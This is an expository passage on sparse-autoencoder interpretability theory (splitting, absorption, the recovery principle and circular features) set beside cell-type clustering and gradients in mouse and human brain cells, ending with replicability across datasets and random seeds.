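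### Dogs and labradors

Dorrell studies an idealized version of SAE training in which the dictionary has to reconstruct each input while keeping the total activation low. Activations cannot be negative, and every direction has length 1. Each input gets the best possible activations, whereas an SAE computes them with a simple encoder. Dorrell asks what must be true of a dictionary that no small change can improve.

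Suppose a dictionary has one latent for dogs and another for labradors, and both fire on a text about a labrador. If the labrador latent's direction is tilted slightly towards the dog direction, the dog latent can fire less on that text. As in the earlier absorption calculation, this lowers the total activation without changing the reconstruction. It is always possible because the dog latent fires wherever the labrador latent does.

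If the labrador latent sometimes fired alone, the same change would push the dog latent's activation below zero on those inputs. Raising the dog latent's activation by a constant everywhere would fix that, but it would add to the penalty on every input. Comparing the saving with this cost gives a condition that any two latents in an optimal dictionary must meet:

$$1 - \cos\theta \;\leq\; \frac{\text{largest activation of labrador while dog is off}}{\text{average activation of labrador}}$$

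Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. For dogs and labradors the right side is zero, so the condition holds only if the two directions are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both latents.

A single exception can be enough to meet the condition. Suppose the labrador latent fires on 1% of inputs, always at strength 1, so its average activation is 0.01. If it fires on one text without the dog latent, the right side is 100, while the left side cannot exceed 2. But meeting the condition does not guarantee that both latents survive. In simulations by Chanin and colleagues, some absorption remained even when the child appeared without its parent 5% of the time.

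A dictionary can remove the overlap by splitting the dog latent into one latent for each breed, or by keeping the dog latent but stopping it from firing on labradors, which is absorption. Either way, only one of the latents fires on any given dog. Mutually exclusive latents meet the condition easily, because each fires at full strength while the others are off. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "any other dog".

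If the dictionary has no labrador latent, the dog latent is still not clean, because a related condition on the reconstruction error makes the dog latent's direction tilt towards the labrador direction.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small. About 3,700 of the latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, which gives roughly 14 million ordered pairs. No pair broke the condition on text like the SAE's training data, but some did on French and German Wikipedia. For example, one latent responds to foreign words within English text, and on French pages it fires so widely that a latent for words such as "as" and "like" fires only alongside it. Whether two latents are parent and child can therefore depend on the dataset.

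The result on the training data fits the theory, but the test is lenient, since one exception per pair is enough to pass.

### One latent per ray

The condition on dogs and labradors applies to a dictionary of any size. Dorrell also works out what happens when latents are unlimited. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, one latent for a blue square had a lower total activation than separate latents for blue and square. Combining any two latents with different directions lowers total activation in the same way, so a dictionary with unlimited latents should use at most one for each input.

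Inputs can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, a half-line starting at the dictionary's fixed offset. The latent fires more strongly for inputs further along the ray. Inputs very close to the offset need no latent, because the penalty for using one would outweigh the better reconstruction. The smallest dictionary that reaches the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray needed to cover the remaining inputs. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, only four fired, one for each arm.

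Splitting therefore stops eventually, but where it stops depends on the data. If the data form a cross, they lie on four rays no matter how many points are sampled. A language model's activations probably lie on nearly as many rays as there are distinct inputs, because texts differ in too many ways for their activations to point in exactly the same direction. More text would then add more rays, so the final number of latents would depend mostly on how much text the researcher had collected.

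### A theory with a fixed list of features

Peng and colleagues start from the assumption that a network has a definite set of features, which they call atoms, and work out what SAEs should then find. They assume that the network represents each input $x$ as

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \cdots + z_M(x)\,a_M$$

where $M$ is the number of features, $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i(x)$ is its strength on that input. No strength is negative, and at most $K$ features are active at once.

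The directions must also be spread out enough that no combination of up to $2K$ of them comes close to cancelling out, though they cannot all be at right angles because $M$ is far larger than the number of dimensions. This requirement ensures that two different sets of features never produce the same activations. The limit is $2K$ because two inputs with $K$ features each can involve $2K$ different features.

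Their first theorem, on uniqueness, assumes that the inputs cover every combination of $K$ features, with strengths that vary freely. No other uncrowded dictionary can then reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ latents per input, and a smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least $2K$ to do so. For example, if a network has 1,000 features with at most eight active at once, a dictionary of 999 must sometimes use at least 16 latents. A dictionary with the same size and the same $K$ must be the original one.

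Separate latents for blue and square reconstruct inputs better than a single "blue square" latent only if the relative strengths of blue and square vary. If the strengths are always equal, the combined latent reconstructs both perfectly. But if an input has two units of blue and one of square, the combined latent can do no better than 1.5 units of each, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. Separate latents can reconstruct any mixture of the two.

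The theorem does not show that such features exist, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that readers could doubt the assumption because the conclusion is so strong. The theorem also applies only to dictionaries that reproduce the activations exactly, whereas real SAEs reproduce them approximately and are probably much smaller than $M$.

### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. Let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for every feature outside the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

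$$p_i \geq C \, T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. The dictionary must allow $K$ active latents per input and have a loss close to the best possible for its size. Each feature must also sometimes occur without each of the others.

As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so more features meet the requirement, and those that already met it still do. A small dictionary should therefore contain the most common features, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones.

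Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a limited vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" use no more vocabulary and describe more situations.

The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose the share of inputs with a feature falls with the square of its rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first. The number of guaranteed features then grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so quadrupling the dictionary would only double the number of guaranteed features. Simulations gave better results. With 4,096 features and eight active on each input, 94–96% of the latents in the smaller SAEs had a counterpart with a similar firing pattern in every larger one.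 The share fell when the researchers allowed far too few latents to be active.

The second theorem does not cover hierarchies, because a child feature never occurs without its parent. A third theorem covers families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. If the family is common enough, a large dictionary has a separate latent for each of the three features, which fires exactly when its feature is active. The latents' directions can still differ from the features' true directions. For instance, a child's latent can leave out part of the parent's direction if the parent's latent fires more strongly to compensate.

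### How a parent can disappear and return

Peng and colleagues use an example about pets to show how these theorems fit with the splitting that earlier researchers saw. Suppose a network has features for pets, cats and dogs, with directions at right angles to one another. A text about a cat contains one unit each of "pet" and "cat", and a text about a dog contains one unit each of "pet" and "dog". The dictionary may have room for one, two or three latents for these features.

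| Latents | What they represent | Activation on a cat text | Activation on a dog text | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | mostly pet, with some cat and dog | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.5 |
| two | pet and cat together | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| | pet and dog together | 0 | 1.41 | |
| three | pet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | cat | 1 | 0 | |
| | dog | 0 | 1 | |

When the dictionary has only one latent, that latent fires on every pet, so it cannot distinguish cats from dogs. When the dictionary has two, one fires only on cats and the other only on dogs. The general pet latent seems to have disappeared, although its direction is still part of both latents. With three latents, the dictionary can again include one that fires on every pet.

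Adding a third latent does not necessarily bring back a separate latent for "pet". The two combined latents already reconstruct these texts perfectly, with only one active at a time. Separate latents for "pet", "cat" and "dog" do better only if the strength of "pet" varies independently of the strengths of "cat" and "dog", and two latents can be active at once. Allowing only one active latent at a time favors the combined latents, however large the dictionary is.

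### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested their predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that each turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs on about 90 million texts, doubling the number of latents from 512 up to 131,072. Each SAE could use a fixed number of latents per text, from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the two largest.

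They first counted how many latents in each SAE had a match in every larger one. A match required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and no latent could match two latents in the same SAE. They also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs from a different random start, which shows how much of the mismatch could come from chance.

| Latents | Gemini, matched in every larger SAE | Nemotron, matched in every larger SAE | Gemini, matched in a retrained SAE of the same size |
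|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

The figure falls from about 70% at 4,096 latents to under half at 32,768. This drop is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because even a retrained SAE of the same size matched only 54.5% of the directions. At 512 latents, by contrast, size made a clear difference, which fits the theory because a very small dictionary leaves out so many features that few are guaranteed. Common latents were also more likely than rare ones to persist in the larger SAEs, as the theory predicts.

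These figures are consistent with Leask and colleagues' finding of novel latents by stitching, because a large dictionary can contain most of a small one and still consist mainly of new latents. Peng and colleagues asked how much of a smaller dictionary survived in larger ones, while Leask and colleagues asked how much of a larger dictionary was missing from a smaller one.

The next test compared SAEs of 16,384 latents trained on different collections of text, such as Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with a median of 1% and a maximum of 15% for principal components fitted to the same collections. Principal components are a weak baseline, because those that explain similar amounts of variation can rotate when the data change slightly. The retrained SAEs are probably a more useful benchmark. A new random start alone can reduce matching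 to between 55% and 87%, so 26–59% is fairly high when the text also differs.

Some latents also matched between the two embedding models. The two models' directions are not comparable, so the researchers compared firing patterns. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE had a counterpart in the largest Nemotron SAE with a correlation of at least 0.7. A pair that responds to trade tariffs had a correlation of 0.65, just below that threshold.

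In the last test, the researchers looked for parents that disappear and return. They used categories with known hierarchies, including the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, they found the latent that best identified its members. On average, parents and children were both easiest to identify in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

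Words starting with "a" showed the predicted dip. The table gives the share of words on which the best "a" latent fired in the Gemini SAEs.

| Latents | "ah" words | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words in place of the "a" latent. The largest SAE also had these separate latents, but its "a" latent still fired on nearly all of the words.

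Dictionary size is probably not the main reason, though. The largest SAEs also allowed 128 active latents per text, compared with 32 in the SAE that lost its "a" latent. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 in the smaller SAEs too, the dip vanished. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that a low L0 produces mixed latents. This test therefore provides little evidence that a larger dictionary alone would bring a parent back.

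### Why the two predictions differ

The theories make different assumptions, and most of the apparent conflict comes from those.

| | Dorrell | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the code sparse | a penalty on total activation | a limit on the number of active latents |
| Dictionary size | unlimited, for the ray result | smaller than the number of features |
| Inputs | a finite set | strengths that vary continuously |
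| Directions | can be almost identical | cannot be crowded together |

The dog latent is unstable in one theory but can survive in the other because the theories use different types of sparsity. The first penalizes total activation, so lowering the dog latent from 1 to 0.9 on labradors reduces the penalty. The second limits the number of active latents, so the same change has no benefit because the dog latent still counts as active. Turning it off completely would allow another latent to be active, but this is unnecessary if the limit equals the true number of active features.

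Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of parent and child latents in their largest Gemini SAE. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. These pairs do not necessarily contradict Dorrell's condition, because the two papers use different definitions. Dorrell's condition rules out pairs in which the child never fires without the parent. Peng and colleagues counted a pair if the parent fired on roughly 70% or more of the child's texts and the pair met some other requirements. Many of their pairs probably have enough exceptions to meet Dorrell's condition. Their SAEs also had no penalty on total activation, so the condition does not strictly apply to them.

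The ray result is also compatible with the uniqueness theorem, even though it describes a dictionary with only one active latent per input, because it concerns a finite set of inputs rather than a continuous range. Two features whose strengths vary independently fill part of a plane. No finite number of rays can cover that region, but 1,000 points sampled from it lie on at most 1,000 rays. The latents for neighbouring rays would also point in almost the same direction, which the uniqueness theorem does not allow.

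Current SAEs are far from one latent per ray. Even the largest one in Peng and colleagues' experiments had about 685 training texts per latent. If the true number of features is much larger than 131,072, adding latents should mostly recover more of them, provided the L0 is right. Once the dictionary has more latents than the network has features, an activation penalty could start to favor the finer and finer combinations that Dorrell describes. Nobody knows how many features a real network has, or whether any SAE has reached that number.

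### What remains in dispute

Nobody knows whether real features are uncrowded enough for the recovery principle, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet conditions of this kind. Peng and colleagues offer some encouraging evidence. Among the latents for words starting with "a" and for their two-letter prefixes, the median cosine similarity was 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 latents and 0.008 in the largest. But the theory requires more than low similarity between pairs. With 128 active latents, it requires that no combination of up to 256 directions nearly cancels out, which is much harder to check.

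The true L0 is also unknown. The recovery principle assumes that every input has exactly $K$ active features, which is unlikely for real text. A short question about hash browns presumably involves fewer features than a paragraph about the history of a city. The simulations suggest that SAEs can tolerate some error in the L0, but not a severe shortage of active latents.

Both theories also describe dictionaries at or near the best possible loss, but training may produce a different kind. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with a penalty on total activation. The data were simulated from 256 known features, some of them in parent–child pairs. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none had a latent that merged two of them. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about 10 to 28 times the true share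 of latents active, and most of their directions were far from the real ones. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained with a faster method over a wider range of settings, gave the same result.

Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents helped more than any other change, but raised the share of recovered features only from 0.1% to 3.6%. Plascencia suggests that the data may be harder than in most simulations, with about eight features active in 64 dimensions. Peng and colleagues also simulated eight active features, but in 512 dimensions, and they limited the number of active latents instead of penalizing activation. The failures therefore do not refute the recovery principle, but they are a reason not to assume that a trained SAE has reached the optimum in either theory.

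The evidence from real models is limited as well. Peng and colleagues tested embeddings of whole texts and name activations inside a language model as the next step. The persistence of latents across dictionary sizes is also indirect evidence, because a bias in the training method could produce the same latents repeatedly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that correlated or hierarchical features can support substantially different decompositions.

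### Broad latents and broad clusters

Peng and colleagues found that larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad latents, whereas k-means clusters only became smaller. Part of this difference is arithmetic. K-means assigns each text to one cluster, so the average cluster contains 0.2% of the texts when there are 512 clusters and less than 0.001% when there are 131,072. Any method that gives each item one label, including Leiden, has the same constraint. The mouse brain atlas has an average of about 12,000 cells in each of its 338 subclasses, but only about 760 in each of its 5,322 clusters. In an SAE that can use 128 latents per text, a food latent can keep all its texts while other latents fire on the ones about potatoes or hash browns. Peng and colleagues caution that the dictionary size and the number of active latents partly determine how common the latents can be, so the pattern alone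 does not show that the broad latents are real features.

If the recovery principle holds for real networks, dictionary size would matter less for features than clustering resolution does for cell types. A dictionary that was too small would mostly give an incomplete list of features, and a larger one would add to it. Raising the resolution for cells usually splits existing clusters, so a biologist has to report a hierarchy to keep the broad groups.

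The latents would still depend on choices other than dictionary size. If L0 is too low, broad latents can disappear at any size. The training text also matters, because a small dictionary recovers only features that are common in that text. For example, an SAE trained on recipes might learn a latent for hash browns at a much smaller size than one for trade tariffs.

The advantage comes more from the method than from anything special about networks. A sparse dictionary of gene activity, with separate elements for cell type and stress, might also keep its broad elements as it grew.

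## Continuous variation among cells and within network representations

The clustering setting matters less when clear gaps separate the groups. But many cells, and perhaps some network representations, vary gradually from one kind to the next.

### Cutting a gradient into clusters

Suppose 1,000 cells are spread evenly along a gradient. A gene's average activity rises steadily from 0 at one end to 10 at the other, and individual cells vary around the average for their position with a standard deviation of 1. A biologist cuts the gradient into equal pieces, calls each piece a cluster, and uses a t-test to compare neighbouring clusters. The table gives typical results for this sample and for one of 100,000 cells.

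| Clusters | Difference between neighbours | p-value, 1,000 cells | p-value, 100,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | below $10^{-200}$ | below $10^{-200}$ |
| 10 | 1 | about $10^{-10}$ | below $10^{-200}$ |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.015 | below $10^{-100}$ |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.5 | about $10^{-10}$ |

With the larger sample, every cluster differs significantly from its neighbours whether the cells are divided into 2, 10, 20 or 50 clusters. No row is more correct than the others. The number of clusters that pass a given threshold grows roughly with the cube root of the number of cells, so a sample 100 times as large supports nearly five times as many clusters.

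These differences are real. Tests against over-clustering guard against differences caused by noise, so they cannot show where to cut here. Requiring a minimum difference between neighbours would stop the cutting, but the count would then depend on the minimum. A minimum of 1 would allow at most ten clusters, and a minimum of 2 would allow at most five.

### Inhibitory neurons in the hippocampus

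To tell a gradient from two separate types, researchers can check whether intermediate cells fill the space between the clusters. *Classes and continua of hippocampal CA1 inhibitory neurons revealed by single-cell transcriptomics* (Harris, Hochgerner and colleagues, 2018) applied this check to 3,663 inhibitory neurons from CA1, a part of the mouse hippocampus. On a two-dimensional map of gene activity, the cells formed ten well-separated "continents". A clustering algorithm divided them further into 49 clusters, 41 of which the researchers matched to known cell types.

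Within a continent, the clusters often blended into one another. The algorithm models each cluster as variation around a single average, so it needs several clusters to cover a gradient. When the researchers repeated the analysis on random subsets of the cells, the number of clusters rose roughly in proportion to the number of cells. It also rose with the amount of RNA read from each cell. They expected a larger sample to produce still more clusters.

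They then compared pairs of clusters by scoring how much better each cell's gene activity fitted one cluster than the other. If the clusters are separate, the scores form two peaks. The statistic $d'$ measures how far apart the two sets of scores are relative to their spread. It was 7.2 for basket cells and axo-axonic (chandelier) cells, whose scores formed two clear peaks. Ivy cells and one kind of neurogliaform cell had a $d'$ of 1.5 and only one peak. A third pair had a $d'$ of 3.1, and its scores overlapped but showed a slight sign of two peaks.

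If the score rose steadily along an even gradient, cutting the gradient in half would give a $d'$ of about 3.5, so a value of 3.1 is weak evidence of a gap. A value of 7.2 is much harder to explain as a divided gradient. Harris and colleagues point out that the values vary so much between pairs that discreteness is a matter of degree.

They also described each cell with one continuous number instead of a cluster label. Cells with high values tended to inhibit other neurons at or near the cell body, while those with low values tended to act on distant branches or on other inhibitory neurons. The values overlapped between clusters and varied within them, so neither description could replace the other. Part of this gradient may reflect temporary states. In somatostatin neurons, the genes that varied with it also tended to respond when mice saw light after a period of darkness, although the correlation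 was only 0.26.

### Shape and electrical behaviour in the motor cortex

A gradient in RNA might matter little if the neurons' shape or electrical behaviour still fell into distinct groups. Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, tested this using Patch-seq, which measures all three in the same neuron. A researcher attaches a fine glass pipette to a neuron, records its response to electric current, fills it with a stain that later reveals its shape, and then draws out some of its contents for RNA sequencing.

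The study collected usable data from 1,329 neurons in 266 mice. The researchers assigned 1,227 of them to 77 of the 90 neuronal types that an earlier clustering of other cells had defined. They could reconstruct the shapes of about half the neurons.

Broad families, such as the somatostatin neurons, mostly had distinct shapes and electrical behaviour. The researchers could usually identify a neuron's family from the ten neurons with the most similar electrical behaviour, although two families of excitatory neurons overlapped heavily.

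The types within a family rarely formed separate groups. Across 200 pairs of types from the same family, similarity in gene activity correlated with similarity in electrical behaviour (0.60). In one family of excitatory neurons, similarity in gene activity also correlated with depth in the cortex (0.70). These neurons changed gradually from the top of the cortex to the bottom rather than forming a separate group for each layer.

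Separate types on a branching tree could also produce these correlations, so the correlations alone don't prove that the variation is continuous. Variation within single types is better evidence. In one type, the neurons whose gene activity was closest to that of a neighbouring type were also more like that neighbour in their electrical behaviour, as we would expect if the boundary between the two types divided a continuous gradient.

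Chandelier cells were an exception, with distinct gene activity and uniform electrical behaviour. Scala and colleagues acknowledge that some variation within types could come from the difficulty of the recordings or from a neuron's exact location. Still, they liken the tree of cortical cell types to a banana tree, with a few big leaves, rather than an olive tree, with many small ones. They warn that a complete inventory of neuron types may be unattainable if the types are not discrete.

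### How common gradients are in the brain

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, looked for gradients in every subclass of the mouse atlas. They imaged the activity of more than 1,100 genes in about 10 million cells, using thin brain slices that preserved each cell's position. Most of the 338 subclasses contained clusters with continuous variation between them, and many of these gradients followed a direction in the brain. In the striatum, a region deep in the brain, two major kinds of neuron changed gradually from the upper outer side to the lower inner side.

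Many of the atlas's 5,322 clusters are therefore probably pieces of gradients. This would help explain why lowering the threshold for some groups added clusters that matched the brain slices better, since narrower pieces of a spatial gradient correspond to narrower regions. These finer clusters can describe real variation without being separate types.

Gradients also occur in human cells. *Interneuron diversity in the human dorsal striatum* reports continuous variation within two abundant subclasses, driven by the same genes in both parts of the striatum studied. But fine divisions can also be sharp. According to Yuste and colleagues, RNA sequencing, recordings of activity and electron microscopy agree almost perfectly on 15 types of bipolar cell in the mouse retina. How finely biologists can divide cells before reaching a gradient seems to depend on the tissue.

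### Circles in language models

An SAE latent can activate at any strength, so one latent can represent every position along a straight gradient, whereas a clustering has to cut the gradient into pieces. A curved gradient is harder for an SAE to represent because no single direction can follow it.

In the best-known curved representation, the days of the week lie in calendar order around a circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this circle in the language models GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. They count a feature as truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude could count as two separate features if they varied independently. The two coordinates of a point on a circle count as one feature, because knowing one coordinate leaves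 at most two possible values for the other.

The circle also seems to affect what a model does. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on questions that involve counting forward from a given day. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that, in these tests, replacing only the circular part of the activations had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

Suppose a representation can fall anywhere on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE may use only one latent at a time. With $m$ latents evenly spaced around the circle, the average squared error is

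$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{m}$$

The error is about 0.18 with four latents, 0.050 with eight and 0.013 with 16. Each doubling cuts it to roughly a quarter but never to zero, so a larger dictionary can always improve the reconstruction by dividing the circle more finely. If two latents can be active at once, three evenly spaced latents reconstruct every point exactly. The same circle could therefore account for three latents or 300, depending on L0 and dictionary size.

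Engels and colleagues expected the sparsity penalty to favour many latents and used this to find the circles. They grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed the activations using one group at a time, and looked for shapes in the reconstructions.

### How real SAEs cover curves

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a curved shape. In compact capture, a few latents act as shared coordinates for the whole shape, like the three latents above. In shattering, each latent covers its own small region. In dilution, which lies between the two, many latents overlap and are partly redundant.

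They first tested SAEs with 512 latents each on simulated data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. Compact capture worked best at an L0 of about four active latents per input, and got worse at higher or lower values. L0 also mattered in the simulations of separate features, but here the wrong value broke up a shape instead of mixing features together.

They then trained five kinds of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over the shapes and kinds of SAE, reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions a shape occupied, a pattern called dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the work by the interpretability company Goodfire,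 gives an example from temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

An interpreter could give each of these latents a sensible label and still miss that they describe one quantity. Counting them would also mislead, since their number depends on how the SAE divided the curve. Bhalla and colleagues therefore propose grouping latents by which ones tend to fire together or exclude one another. The method recovered known shapes, such as those for colour and temperature, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider it a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups unreliable.

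### Whether the curves are really continuous

A smooth curve through a few points does not show that the model uses the space between them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this for the weekdays, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. At an early layer, they moved the activation for a weekday around the circle that the weekdays form, and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. The effect changed little near each day but rapidly between days. Moving the activation at a late layer gave smoother changes, so earlier reports of smooth behaviour may partly reflect which layer researchers intervened at.

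They also looked for something that the spaces between days could represent, such as the time of day, with late Monday lying closer to Tuesday. Stating a time shifted the activation in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the weekday halfway towards its neighbour changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

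When a sentence was less definite about which of two days it meant, the activation mostly moved towards the centre of the circle instead of around it, so uncertainty did not fill the gaps between days either. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the preceding words shifted the activations for all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted that shared shift, seven distinct clusters remained.

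There is a good case for dividing weekdays into seven groups. This result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour or temperature, because the calendar has seven discrete days. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts for future work, and they caution that researchers do not fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others.

Peng and colleagues, who defend a theory of atomic features, reply that correlated activations of separate features can also produce curves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an example in which compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features gives a similar circle. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the shape alone whether to count one circular feature or twelve one-dimensional ones.

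### Discrete families with gradients inside them

The evidence indicates that gaps separate many broad families of cells, and that cells vary continuously within many of these families. Several laboratories have found this pattern using RNA, electrical recordings, cell shape and location in the brain. A biologist can reasonably count the broad families, but where cells vary continuously, it makes more sense to report a cell's position along the gradient than to count types.

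The evidence from networks is much narrower. Researchers have mostly studied concepts with an obvious order, such as dates and temperatures, often using sentences written to vary only that concept. Nobody seems to have surveyed a network's representations the way Zhang, Pan and colleagues surveyed the mouse brain's subclasses, so the share of latents that are pieces of curves is unknown. In the weekday results, the fine divisions are sharp but the overall shape looks continuous, which is the reverse of the pattern in many cell families.

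## Whether the same groups return in new data and new runs

If a boundary between two groups follows a real gap, it should reappear when researchers measure other cells or train another SAE. A boundary that an algorithm placed along a gradient is less likely to reappear in the same place.

### Nine datasets from the mouse motor cortex

Yao and colleagues (2021) ran an unusually thorough test of whether the same groups of cells return in new data, using the mouse primary motor cortex, a region that controls movement. Several laboratories produced nine datasets from different mice. Seven measured RNA in a total of 526,373 cells or nuclei, using several sequencing methods. One measured methylation (chemical marks on DNA that help control genes) in about 9,900 nuclei, and one measured which stretches of DNA were open for use in 81,196 nuclei.

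Clustering the seven RNA datasets together gave 116 types, while the methylation data alone gave 42 and the open-DNA data gave 33. To see how much the number of cells mattered, the researchers took random samples of neurons from each dataset and clustered them with Leiden. The number of clusters rose with the logarithm of the number of cells, so each doubling added about the same number of clusters, and it levelled off near 80,000 cells. The curves looked similar for all three kinds of measurement. All the samples were clustered at the same resolution, so the curves can't show whether that resolution was right.

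### Testing clusters on genes that did not form them

To compare resolutions, Yao and colleagues hid some of the genes from the clustering algorithm:

1. Divide the genes into two halves, keeping all the genes on a chromosome together.
2. Cluster all the cells using only one half of the genes.
3. Set aside a fifth of the cells. Among the rest, calculate each cluster's average activity for the hidden genes.
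4. Use these averages to predict the hidden genes in the cells set aside, and measure the squared error.

Testing clusters on genes that were not used to create them avoids double-dipping. It also penalizes clusters that are too broad, because their averages mix different cells, and clusters that are too narrow, because each average rests on too few cells to be reliable.

A simplified calculation shows where the balance lies. Suppose a cluster has $n$ training cells, and a hidden gene varies within it with variance $\sigma^2$. Predicting a new cell from the cluster's average gives an expected squared error of

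$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Splitting the cluster into two random halves raises this error to $\sigma^2(1 + 2/n)$. If the halves really differ by $\delta$ in that gene, the split also removes an error of about $\delta^2/4$, so splitting improves the prediction when $\delta$ exceeds roughly $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The halves must differ by a fifth of a standard deviation with 100 training cells, but by only a fiftieth with 10,000. Even this test therefore supports finer clusters as the sample grows, and pieces of a gradient can pass it.

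The results fit this reasoning. With enough cells, nearly every dataset supported at least about 100 clusters, and the largest RNA datasets supported up to about 600. Yao and colleagues think that the finest clusters capture real structure, but that some of it is probably continuous variation within types. The error stayed close to its lowest value over a wide range of cluster counts, so the exact minimum means little.

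In a stricter version, the researchers clustered eight of the datasets together, again using half of the genes, and then tested the clusters in each dataset separately. The test supported at most about 100 clusters in one of the most detailed RNA datasets. Much of the extra detail in a single large dataset therefore did not carry over.

### Scoring how well a cluster matches

Clustering several datasets together could create false agreement, so Yao and colleagues also clustered the RNA datasets separately and looked for matches. They used MetaNeighbor, which takes a cluster from one dataset and ranks the cells of another by how similar their gene activity is to that cluster's. The replicability score is the probability that a random cell from the best-matching cluster ranks above a random cell from the second-best. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

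The test is demanding because it compares only the two best matches. If it compared every other cell, a poor match could score highly, since most neurons look alike next to a blood-vessel cell. Two clusters also had to be each other's best match to count as the same group.

By this measure, 70 clusters scored above 0.7 in at least two datasets. The researchers also scored several joint clusterings, and the median score was above 0.8 for those with fewer than 50 clusters and about 0.7 for those with 50 to 120. At 0.7, a cell from the wrong cluster ranks higher than one from the right cluster three times in ten, so many of the finer boundaries are unclear.

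| Test | Clusters supported |
|---|---|
| hidden genes, within one dataset | about 100 to 600, given enough cells |
| hidden genes, after clustering eight datasets together | up to about 100 |
| RNA datasets clustered separately, score above 0.7 | 70 |
| three standard software packages without special tuning | about 30 to 50 before replicability became limited |

Yao and colleagues concluded that the data support a range of roughly 30 to 116 types rather than a single number. The upper end is the number of types in their own joint RNA clustering, so it is not a natural limit.

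### Sparse autoencoders that differ only in their starting values

SAE researchers usually run an easier test, in which they keep the network, data and settings the same and change only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs this way on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

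An algorithm then paired every latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

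Training SAEs with more random seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these were still easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the most similar latent in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A sensible label is therefore poor evidence that a latent will return in another run.

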